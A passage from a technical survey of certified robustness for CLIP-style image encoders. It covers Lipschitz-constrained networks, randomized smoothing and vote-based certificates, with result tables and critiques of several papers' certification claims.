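Comparing two variants doesn't strictly require the projection, because the earlier formula for raw outputs also applies. That formula multiplies the radius by the length of the reference's raw output. The advantage of projection is that, as long as the outputs have length 1, a perturbation $\delta$ of one image changes its distance from another by at most $\|\delta\|_2$. This is useful for image retrieval, which compares a query with many images.

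In the first stage of training, the network learns to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet images, without the projection or the labels. It is also trained to give colour-altered copies of an image the same embedding, which discourages it from relying too much on colour. In the second stage, Ghazanfari and colleagues add the projection and fine-tune the network on NIGHT with a hinge loss. LipSim's hinge margin goes up to 0.5, compared with 0.05 in DreamSim's training.

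The table gives agreement with people before and after attacks on the reference image. Each row after the first covers attacks with the stated l2 budget.

| Attack budget | LipSim | DreamSim | CLIP | OpenCLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.58% | 96.16% | 93.91% | 95.45% | 94.52% |
| 0.5 | 82.89% | 46.27% | 29.93% | 72.31% | 81.91% |
| 1.0 | 79.82% | 16.66% | 8.44% | 42.32% | 59.04% |
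| 2.0 | 72.20% | 0.93% | 1.20% | 11.84% | 19.29% |
| 3.0 | 61.84% | 0.93% | 0.27% | 3.28% | 6.35% |

LipSim agrees with people less often than the other metrics on clean images, but its agreement drops far less under attack. It is also the only one with certified scores, which depend on the hinge margin used in training.

| LipSim's score | Hinge margin 0.2 | Hinge margin 0.4 | Hinge margin 0.5 |
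|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.58% | 83.33% | 82.89% |
| Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | 62.88% | 65.40% | 66.39% |
| Certified at 72/255 (0.28) | 35.36% | 43.69% | 44.90% |
| Certified at 108/255 (0.42) | 11.18% | 21.11% | 23.46% |

Raising the hinge margin from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the score on clean images by 2.7 percentage points and more than doubles the certified score at the largest l2 radius. For 224 by 224 images, that radius converts to an l-infinity radius of only 0.28/255.

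The certified and attacked scores are far apart. Judging by its clean score of 85.58%, the LipSim model in the first table appears to be the one with a hinge margin of 0.2. If so, its certified score at a radius of 0.42 is 11.18%, and its score under an attack with a larger budget of 0.5 is 82.89%. Its true robust score at 0.42 could be between 11.18% and 82.89%, or slightly higher, because the attack only gives an upper bound for a budget of 0.5.

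Part of this gap comes from using embeddings of length 1. The difference between an embedding's cosines with two vectors cannot exceed the distance between those vectors, so with L = 1 the formula never gives a radius above 1. It therefore cannot certify any of LipSim's performance at budgets of 2 and 3, however robust the model is. The same limit would apply to a CLIP classifier whose normalised embedding had a Lipschitz constant of 1. At 224 by 224 pixels, its radius after conversion to l-infinity could not exceed 0.66/255.

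### LipSim against adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compared LipSim with adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders. The CLIP encoders in this table are ConvNeXt models, a modern convolutional design, and were not trained on NIGHT, whereas LipSim was, with a hinge margin of 0.5.

| Encoder | No attack | l-infinity attack, 4/255 | l2 attack, 3 |
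|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |

The fine-tuned encoders do better than LipSim in every column. On clean images, they also match human judgments more often than unmodified CLIP does, although the fine-tuning lowers accuracy on ordinary classification. Croce and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning makes the encoder rely on features that matter more to people.

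The l-infinity test favors the fine-tuned encoders, which were trained against exactly that budget. It also allows perturbations with l2 norms of up to 6.09, twice the budget of the l2 test. But TeCoA and FARE also do better under the l2 attack, which they were not trained against.

A second comparison uses the encoders to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. An l-infinity attack of 8/255 designed to make such images look safe lowers the FARE encoder's detection rate from 92.2% to 75.0%, LipSim's from 65.8% to 26.2%, and unmodified CLIP's from 91.6% to 4.2%.

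LipSim's advantage over the fine-tuned encoders is that its certified scores are proven, so a better attack cannot lower them, though they cover only radii of 0.42 or less. Its scores under attack have no such guarantee. At an l2 budget of 3, Croce and colleagues measured 53.1%, where Ghazanfari and colleagues had reported 61.84%, possibly because the attack or model version differed. A better attack could also lower the fine-tuned encoders' scores.

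### Networks designed for l-infinity

A network can avoid the costly conversion from l2 if its layers have a constant of 1 in l-infinity. For a matrix, that means that the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. This restricts the network more than it may seem to. The larger of two numbers, $\max(a, b)$, has an l-infinity constant of 1, since changing both inputs by at most 0.1 changes the result by at most 0.1. For non-negative inputs, a ReLU network can compute it as

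$$\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

The absolute values of the weights in the row for $b - a$ add up to 2. Halving the row satisfies the limit, but the next layer then has to double the result, and the absolute values in that layer's row add up to 3. Dividing the output by 3 would restore a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it would also make every margin three times smaller.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* shows that this is a general problem. Networks that alternate norm-bounded linear layers with elementwise activations lose expressive power in l-infinity, even with only two inputs. Functions that compare or sort coordinates, such as GroupSort, avoid the problem.

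L-infinity-distance networks replace the usual neuron with

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b.$$

By the triangle inequality, moving $x$ by some l-infinity distance changes $u$ by at most that distance, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 for any $w$ and $b$. For two inputs between 0 and 1, a neuron with $w = (-1, -1)$ and $b = -1$ outputs exactly the larger input. The drawback is that only the coordinate of $x$ furthest from its counterpart in $w$ affects the output, so each training step sends a gradient to just one coordinate per neuron.

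SortNet, which appeared earlier in the detector of Zhang and colleagues, generalises this neuron. It sorts the coordinates' distances from $w$ and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values total at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest distance gives the l-infinity-distance neuron, while spreading the weight lets more coordinates contribute.

These networks output class scores directly, and the l-infinity radius is half the margin. Using one as CLIP's image encoder would be less favourable because the margin would be divided by the l1 distance between text vectors, which can be far larger than their l2 distance.

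### Transformers with a bound

Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that does have a finite constant on all inputs. L2 self-attention scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between their query and key instead of by a dot product, so a token pays little attention to tokens far away from it. In the earlier case with tokens at 0, $t$ and $-t$, and all weights equal to 1, the slope at the first token becomes

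$$\frac{1 + 4t^2 e^{-t^2}}{1 + 2e^{-t^2}}.$$

The slope is 1.42 at $t = 1$ and almost exactly 1 at $t = 10$, where dot-product attention had a slope of 67. The general bound still grows with the number of tokens.

LipsFormer, a 2023 vision transformer, uses cosine similarity for its attention scores. It also replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and so has a Lipschitz constant close to 1. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) notes that the LipsFormer paper reports tests on ImageNet but no estimate of the model's Lipschitz constant and no robust accuracy.

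CertViT starts from a pretrained transformer with L2 attention and alternates between reducing the layers' Lipschitz constants and recovering accuracy. Menon and colleagues, who built LipShiFT, know of no other earlier vision transformer with a reported Lipschitz constant. LipShiFT doesn't use attention. It moves some channels of each token to neighbouring positions, which mixes information across the image without changing vector lengths.

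The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255. Tiny ImageNet consists of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. CHORD LiResNet is a convolutional network.

| Dataset | CertViT | LipShiFT | CHORD LiResNet | LipShiFT's constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.1% / 33.1% | 71.8% / 63.2% | 87.0% / 78.1% | 192.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% / 9.1% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 62.1% / 50.1% | 47.7 |
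| Tiny ImageNet | 36.3% / 2.3% | 36.2% / 28.1% | 48.4% / 37.0% | 26.69 |

The convolutional network was also trained on synthetic images. Adding such images to LipShiFT's training raises its certified accuracy to 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on CIFAR-100, which closes little of the gap. Brau and colleagues conclude that no transformer they know of has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

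LipShiFT has a seemingly large constant for a certified model, 192, but its scores can also be large. Under the $\sqrt{2}$ formula, an image needs a margin of about 38 to reach a radius of 36/255. Constants for class scores can therefore be compared between models only if the margins are also known.

It is also doubtful that 192 is a proved upper bound. Menon and colleagues compute the constant by power iteration, which can underestimate it. They then multiply it by 1 minus the dropout rate (the fraction of neurons randomly switched off during training). In standard implementations, dropout is inactive after training, so it does not reduce the finished network's constant. At a dropout rate of 0.6, this adjustment would make the reported radii 2.5 times as large. In their tests, that rate gave the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to the adjustment, and the lowest clean accuracy.

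LipShiFT keeps 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks at the same radius, slightly above the certified 63.2%. This result is consistent with the certificates, but it doesn't prove that the Lipschitz constant is correct.

### Lipschitz networks at the scale of ImageNet

Most Lipschitz networks have had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales them to between 1 and 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, these larger models' certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 is up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models. At 224 by 224 pixels, this radius converts to 0.66/255 in l-infinity.

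LipNeXt has no attention and no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore moves information between positions by shifting some channels, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

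LipNeXt's optimiser moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. Each update multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small matrix $A$, which the program approximates with the first few terms of a series. For the smallest updates it uses $I + A + \tfrac12 A^2$, and the approximation error stretches some vectors by up to about two parts in ten million. These errors would add up over many thousands of steps, so the program restores orthogonality, up to rounding error, after every pass through the data. Brau and colleagues caution that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the system.

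More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to 8 percentage points in certified accuracy from generated images, and a CIFAR-10 study in which doubling the training set added about 5%. CLIP's 400 million captioned images might therefore help train a Lipschitz encoder, but the networks described here were trained on far fewer images, without captions. LipSim is the closest to CLIP, but it is trained to reproduce only image embeddings and has no text encoder.

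Photographs are usually far enough apart in l2 that an encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could still give them very different embeddings. CLIP's small margins are a more serious problem. If such an encoder matched CLIP's scores exactly, it would certify a radius of only 0.085 for the running example. An encoder with the same constant would have to learn larger margins than CLIP's to certify a much larger radius.

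## Randomized smoothing of an unconstrained CLIP encoder

Randomized smoothing gives an ordinary CLIP encoder a known Lipschitz constant without retraining it. The system adds different random noise to many copies of an image, encodes each copy and averages the embeddings. This average changes slowly with the pixels even if the encoder's own output changes abruptly, and its Lipschitz constant depends only on the strength of the noise.

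### Why the average has a known constant

Let $\eta$ be noise that adds an independent Gaussian value, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value. The smoothed encoder is

$$\bar z(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,z(x+\eta)\,].$$

The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud around it, and the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form the same cloud shifted by $\delta$. The encoder gives a noisy image the same embedding whichever cloud it came from, so only the parts that don't overlap can make the average embeddings differ. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a perturbation of length 0.085, the clouds share 86.5% of their probability. In the worst case, the other 13.5% switches from one embedding to its opposite, a distance of 2, and the average moves by 0.27.

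The exact constant comes from a derivative. Moving $x$ in a unit direction $u$ changes the smoothed embedding at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,z(x+\eta)\,\langle u, \eta\rangle\,].$$

This formula differentiates the Gaussian density and leaves the encoder alone, so the encoder needs no derivative and need not even be continuous. Embeddings have length at most 1, so the rate is at most $\mathbb{E}|\langle u,\eta\rangle|/\sigma^2$. The product $\langle u,\eta\rangle$ is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The smoothed encoder therefore has an l2 constant of at most

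$$L = \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma} \approx \frac{0.80}{\sigma},$$

which is 3.19 at $\sigma = 0.25$, 1.60 at 0.5 and 0.80 at 1. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, apply this constant to CLIP and credit it to work by Pautov and colleagues from 2022.

The bound holds on all inputs. Attention, layer normalisation and the final scaling to length 1 do not invalidate it, because the only property of the encoder the proof uses is the length of its output.

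### What the constant applies to

The Lipschitz constant applies only to the smoothed encoder, because smoothing leaves the ordinary CLIP encoder unchanged. The certificates therefore cover a deployed system only if it uses the smoothed encoder for every image. If an operator certifies images with the smoothed encoder but answers users with ordinary CLIP because it is faster, none of those answers are certified.

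The certificate must also use the smoothed encoder's margin. If the gap of 0.06 in the running example stayed the same under noise, the radius would be $0.06/(3.19 \times 0.707) = 0.027$ at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.11 at $\sigma = 1$. But stronger noise hides more of the image, so the gap may shrink or disappear.

The averaged embedding has length less than 1 whenever the noisy copies have different embeddings, so the operator must measure the gap before rescaling the average to length 1.

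### Counting votes

Smoothing can also ignore the size of the gap. Each noisy copy votes for the class that CLIP gives it, and the system returns the class with the most votes. If a noisy copy votes for the winning class with probability $p$ above one half, the winner cannot change within the l2 radius

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with probability 99%.

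The worst case is a classifier whose decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to the perturbation. If noisy copies of the image fall on the correct side with probability $p$, the plane is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the image. Moving the image onto the plane reduces that probability to one half. For any other classifier with the same $p$, the image must move at least as far before the probability falls to one half.

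At $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16 in l2, which converts to 0.76/255 in l-infinity for a 224 by 224 image.

Voting suits CLIP because its cosine gaps can be tiny yet stable. Suppose that at $\sigma = 0.25$ the gap in the running example averages 0.06 over the noisy copies, and that the predicted class wins on 99% of them. The averaged embedding then gives a radius of 0.027, while voting gives 0.58, about 22 times as large.

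### Samples, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it by sampling. In the standard procedure, which Nirala and colleagues use for CLIP, the system classifies a small batch of noisy copies and picks the most common class. It then classifies a new, much larger batch and counts how many copies are assigned to that class. The Clopper–Pearson bound turns this count into a lower bound on $p$ that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. If the lower bound is not above one half, the system abstains.

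The second batch has to be new because the winning class's share of the first batch tends to be higher than its true probability. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure returns a radius larger than the true $p$ supports in at most one run in 1,000.

The number of copies limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label. The table gives this limit for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | l2 radius | l-infinity radius at 224 by 224 |
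|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.49/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 0.81/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 1.05/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 1.25/255 |

The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that counts infinitely many votes. A real system counts only finitely many, also when it classifies the attacked image, so near the edge of the certified radius, where the true majority is small, it may abstain or occasionally pick the wrong class.

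### Reusing noise when the prompts change

Nirala and colleagues needed about 67 seconds to certify one ImageNet image for CLIP's ResNet-50, using 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Each new set of prompts makes a new classifier that needs its own certificates, so their 2023 work looked for ways to avoid repeating the whole process for each set.

The most effective method saves the image embeddings of all the noisy copies, which don't depend on the prompts. A new set of prompts then requires only dot products and a new count. This takes 1.44 seconds and gives exactly the same radius, but the saved embeddings take up hundreds of megabytes per image for each noise level. The method helps only with images the system has already processed, because a new image, including one that an attacker has altered, needs its own noisy copies.

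To save storage, Nirala and colleagues also fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the saved embeddings and sampled from it to get votes. This was about 137 times as fast as the standard procedure, compared with 46 times for using the saved embeddings directly, but it overestimated some of the larger radii. Lowering the estimated probability by 1% almost always corrected this in their tests, though they describe the method as a heuristic that gives no provable certificate.

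Another method reuses a certificate from an earlier prompt. It runs 10,000 noisy copies of the image and looks for a known prompt whose votes differ from the new prompt's on less than 1% of them. It then subtracts an upper bound on the disagreement from the known prompt's $p$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, about 30% of 500 test images had such a match among 70 known prompts. Similar wording did not reliably predict a similar $p$, and even prompts whose text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.98 could give very different values.

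For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, borrowing made certification 1.68 times as fast as certifying from scratch at $\sigma = 0.12$, but slightly slower at $\sigma = 1$. The stated confidence is also too high. The method uses the same noisy copies to pick the best of 70 prompts and to bound the disagreement, so the chance that the bound is wrong could be up to 70 times the stated chance.

### A certificate for the embedding

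*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies the embedding itself, so that different tasks can reuse the result. The paper tests CLIP ViT-L/14 and two newer encoders of the same kind, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP.

Let $c$ be the average cosine between the embeddings of the noisy copies and the ordinary embedding of the clean image, and let $S = (1+c)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1. For every perturbation of l2 length at most $\varepsilon$, they prove

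$$\cos\big(\bar z(x+\delta),\, z(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

provided that the right-hand side is positive. The proof treats each noisy copy's cosine as a partial vote. For any score between 0 and 1, smoothing ensures that $\Phi^{-1}$ of the average score changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The vote certificate is the special case in which every score is either 0 or 1.

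The cosine therefore stays at or above 0.5 within a radius of $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(S) - 0.674)$. For example, if the noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.8 with the clean embedding and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the radius is 0.30.

Encoders trained on clean images usually have a low average cosine under noise. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder's weights unchanged and raise the cosine by adding two networks, neither of which has to be Lipschitz. The first, a denoiser with about 10 million parameters, cleans each noisy copy before it enters the encoder. The second, a small network, adjusts the embedding to bring it closer to the clean image's embedding.

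They trained the modules on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on 2,500 other images from the same classes, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives, for $\sigma = 0.5$, the share of images whose cosine provably stays above 0.5.

| Encoder | Added module | l2 radius 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 35.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
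| CLIP | Yes | 99.5% | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.8% | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | No | 51.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.134 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 99.7% | 98.1% | 56.4% | 2.3% | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | No | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.009 |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 90.9% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 0.363 |

At an l2 budget of 1, CLIP with the module kept the cosine above 0.5 on every tested image under attacks designed to lower it. The stronger of the two attacks reduced the share of images above 0.5 to 58.2% at a budget of 4 and to 5.4% at a budget of 8. At a radius of 0.5, the true share of images that stay above this cosine threshold for CLIP therefore lies between the certified 37.2% and 100%.

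These certificates seem to leave out the sampling error. Xia and colleagues describe a lower confidence bound for the votes of a comparison method, but none for their own average cosine. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded numbers, would give one. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, it lowers $S$ by 0.019 and reduces the example's radius from 0.30 to 0.25.

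### From the cosine to a prediction

A bound on the cosine also protects a prediction if it keeps the embedding on the correct side of every boundary between classes. The smoothed embedding of the perturbed image then gives the same class as the ordinary embedding of the clean image, provided that the cosine between the two exceeds

$$\gamma = \max_{j\neq y}\sqrt{1 - \frac{g_j(x)^2}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2^2}}.$$

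In the running example, $\gamma$ is 0.996, so this method can certify a radius only if the noisy copies have an average cosine above 0.996 with the clean embedding. Voting has a much weaker requirement, because noise may move the embedding a long way as long as the predicted class still wins the vote.

Xia and colleagues avoid such small margins on ImageNet by training a classification layer for the 50 classes instead of using text prompts. The table shows the share of images that are correctly classified and certified at $\sigma = 0.5$ with the added module.

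| Encoder and method | Clean accuracy | l2 radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine bound | 95.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| CLIP, votes | 95.6% | 86.8% | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| SigLIP 2, cosine bound | 97.7% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| EVA-CLIP, cosine bound | 96.6% | 86.4% | 71.3% | 57.3% |

The module accounts for much of this. Without it, the cosine bound certifies 6.6% of CLIP's predictions at a radius of 1.0, and adding only the denoiser raises that to 46.7%.

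Wide margins between the classes cannot fully explain the larger radii, although Xia and colleagues attribute the radii to them. At $\sigma = 0.5$, even the widest possible margin makes the radius for a prediction only 0.34 larger than the radius for a cosine of 0.5. A prediction radius of 1.0 would therefore need a cosine radius of at least 0.66, but only 9.2% of the CLIP images have a cosine radius of 0.625 or more. The classification figures are possible if the similarity is measured on the output of the trained layer, but they would then be certificates for a trained 50-class model rather than for CLIP's own embedding.

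On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the task is to find the right caption for each image without further training. At $\sigma = 0.25$, CLIP with the module finds it for 56.1% of images. The certified share is 19.6% at a radius of 0.125 and 9.3% at 0.5. Xia and colleagues attribute the low figures to the similarity of many captions, which leaves small margins.

Even the 9.3% is hard to reconcile with the formula. Keeping the top caption is a stricter requirement than keeping a cosine of 0.5 unless the gap is at least 0.87 times the distance between text vectors, and in the running example it is 0.085 times that distance. At the same radius and noise level, at most a negligible share of the ImageNet images met the weaker requirement. Either the COCO images are far more stable under noise than the ImageNet images, or the calculation differs from the published formula.

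Xia and colleagues list two limitations. Their certificates mainly cover l2 perturbations, and they can guarantee a prediction only when it depends on cosine similarity alone, which excludes models that generate free text.

They nevertheless tested smoothing in LLaVA-1.5, which feeds image embeddings to a language model. One l-infinity attack at 16/255 reduced its accuracy on ten ImageNet classes to 3.8%, but with smoothing and the added module, accuracy under that attack was 87.2%. They averaged only eight noisy copies of each image to keep the added time to 0.36 seconds per image. That is too few for a certificate, since even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.42 at 99.9% confidence. The attack's perturbations can also have an l2 length of 24, more than 50 times CLIP's average certified radius.

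### Protecting example images

Lai and colleagues use the smoothed encoder's Lipschitz constant to address a different threat. Their classifier learns each category from a few labelled images, and the attacker alters those images rather than the image being classified.

The main tests use five classes with ten examples each. For every class, the classifier measures the distances from the test image's embedding to the ten example embeddings, discards the largest and smallest, and adds up the rest. It also accounts for how close the test image and the examples are to the class's text vector. Discarding the extreme distances limits the effect of a few altered examples.

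The basic version lets the attacker replace some examples with anything. The smoothed version assumes the attacker changes each altered example by at most 0.1 in l2. With $\sigma = 1$, its embedding can move by at most $0.80 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, which limits how much every distance can change. Another version removes noise from the copies with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct images from noise.

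The table shows results on Tiered-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet for this kind of task. Each column after the first gives the share of test images that are classified correctly and certified for the stated number of altered examples.

| Version | No attack | 1 altered | 3 altered | 5 altered | 7 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, any alteration | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Smoothed, alterations up to 0.1 | 84% | 66% | 42% | 20% | 8% |
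| Smoothed and denoised, alterations up to 0.1 | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% |

The smoothed versions certify against more altered examples, but only because those alterations are small. An alteration of length 0.1 can change 650 of an image's 150,528 values by one level each. Each percentage comes from only 50 test images, so one image accounts for two percentage points. With denoising, ten groups of five test images took 3,678 seconds, compared with 51 for smoothing alone and about 5 for the basic version.

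Lai and colleagues average the embeddings of 1,000 noisy copies of an image. To bound the sampling error, they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the distance between two such averages. The inequality does not justify this step, because it covers averages of single numbers and the distance between two averages is not an average. A bound for vectors, derived from McDiarmid's inequality, allows an error of up to 0.15 in each averaged embedding at 99.9% confidence. That is almost twice the 0.08 change that an attacker can cause, so a strict certificate would need more copies or a tighter bound.

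### Models that answer in text

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over a fixed list of classes, but a model that describes images or answers questions can word the same answer in many ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model to sort the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless". It adds noise only to the image and leaves the text of the question unchanged.

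The sorting model can make mistakes. If it mislabels each kind of answer at the same rate $e$ and labels an answer harmless with probability $q$, the true probability of a harmless answer is

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

When $q$ is above one half and $e$ is below one half, this value is at least $q$. Seferis and colleagues conclude that $q$ gives a valid radius even if the error rate is unknown.

That conclusion depends on equal error rates for both kinds of answer. Suppose the model gives a harmless answer to only 45% of the noisy copies, and the sorter mistakes 30% of the harmful answers for harmless ones but never makes the opposite mistake. It then labels 61.5% of the answers harmless, so the procedure would certify a harmless majority even though most of the answers are harmful. The radius would still be correct for the sorter's labels.

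Seferis and colleagues pair LLaVA 1.6 with images and harmful requests, such as asking how to rob a bank. They certify that no small change to the image turns a majority of harmless answers into a majority of harmful ones. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the average certified radius from 10,000 noisy copies is similar to those of image classifiers. For at least one request, they could not certify a radius because the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise.

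Using 100 noisy copies of an image instead of 10,000 keeps about half of the average certified radius and loses about 15% of the certified accuracy. On four A100 GPUs, 100 copies take 2.8 seconds and 1,000 take about 38. A prediction without smoothing takes about 1.6 seconds, as does running up to 50 copies in parallel.

Seferis and colleagues note that the smoothed system outputs a classification rather than a text reply. They leave changes to the text input for future work. Gaussian noise could be added to the text's embeddings, but it has no obvious equivalent for changes to letters or words.

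### Why the l-infinity radius shrinks with dimension

Gaussian smoothing gives an l-infinity radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{d}$. Researchers have looked for other noise distributions to avoid the factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Three 2020 papers, by Greg Yang, Avrim Blum, Aounon Kumar and their respective co-authors, showed that l-infinity radii from smoothing shrink as the dimension grows.

To see why, suppose the base classifier looks only at the image's average brightness, and the attacker brightens every pixel value by $\varepsilon$. This shifts the average by $\varepsilon$. Independent noise with standard deviation $s$ at each of the $d$ pixel values changes the average by an amount with standard deviation only $s/\sqrt{d}$. Once $\varepsilon$ is a few times larger than $s/\sqrt{d}$, the attack outweighs the noise and the votes flip. A certificate based only on vote counts must hold for every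 base classifier, including this one, so its radius cannot exceed a few times $s/\sqrt{d}$.

Correlating the noise between pixels doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can raise some values and lower others, and the classifier can measure that pattern. If $s^2$ is the average variance over the pixel values, there is always some pattern for which the measurement noise has a standard deviation of at most $s/\sqrt{d}$. For $p = 0.99$, an inequality that holds for any distribution with a finite variance then limits the radius to about $11s/\sqrt{d}$. The Gaussian certificate reaches $2.33s/\sqrt{d}$, so other noise could improve on it by at most a factor of 4.7.

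Certifying a radius of 8/255 with $p = 0.99$ at 224 by 224 pixels would require Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.2. Any other noise distribution would need a standard deviation of at least 1.1. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so either amount of noise would obscure the image.

The problem does not affect the l1 norm, although Nirala and colleagues state that it affects every norm other than l2. The l1 norm is never smaller than the l2 norm, so the same radius certified in l2 is also valid in l1.

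These limits apply to what can be proved from vote counts. CLIP does not classify photographs by average brightness, and a smoothed CLIP model might withstand attacks of 8/255 even if its vote counts cannot certify that it does. The same argument does not limit certificates that use further information about the model, such as its slope under noise.
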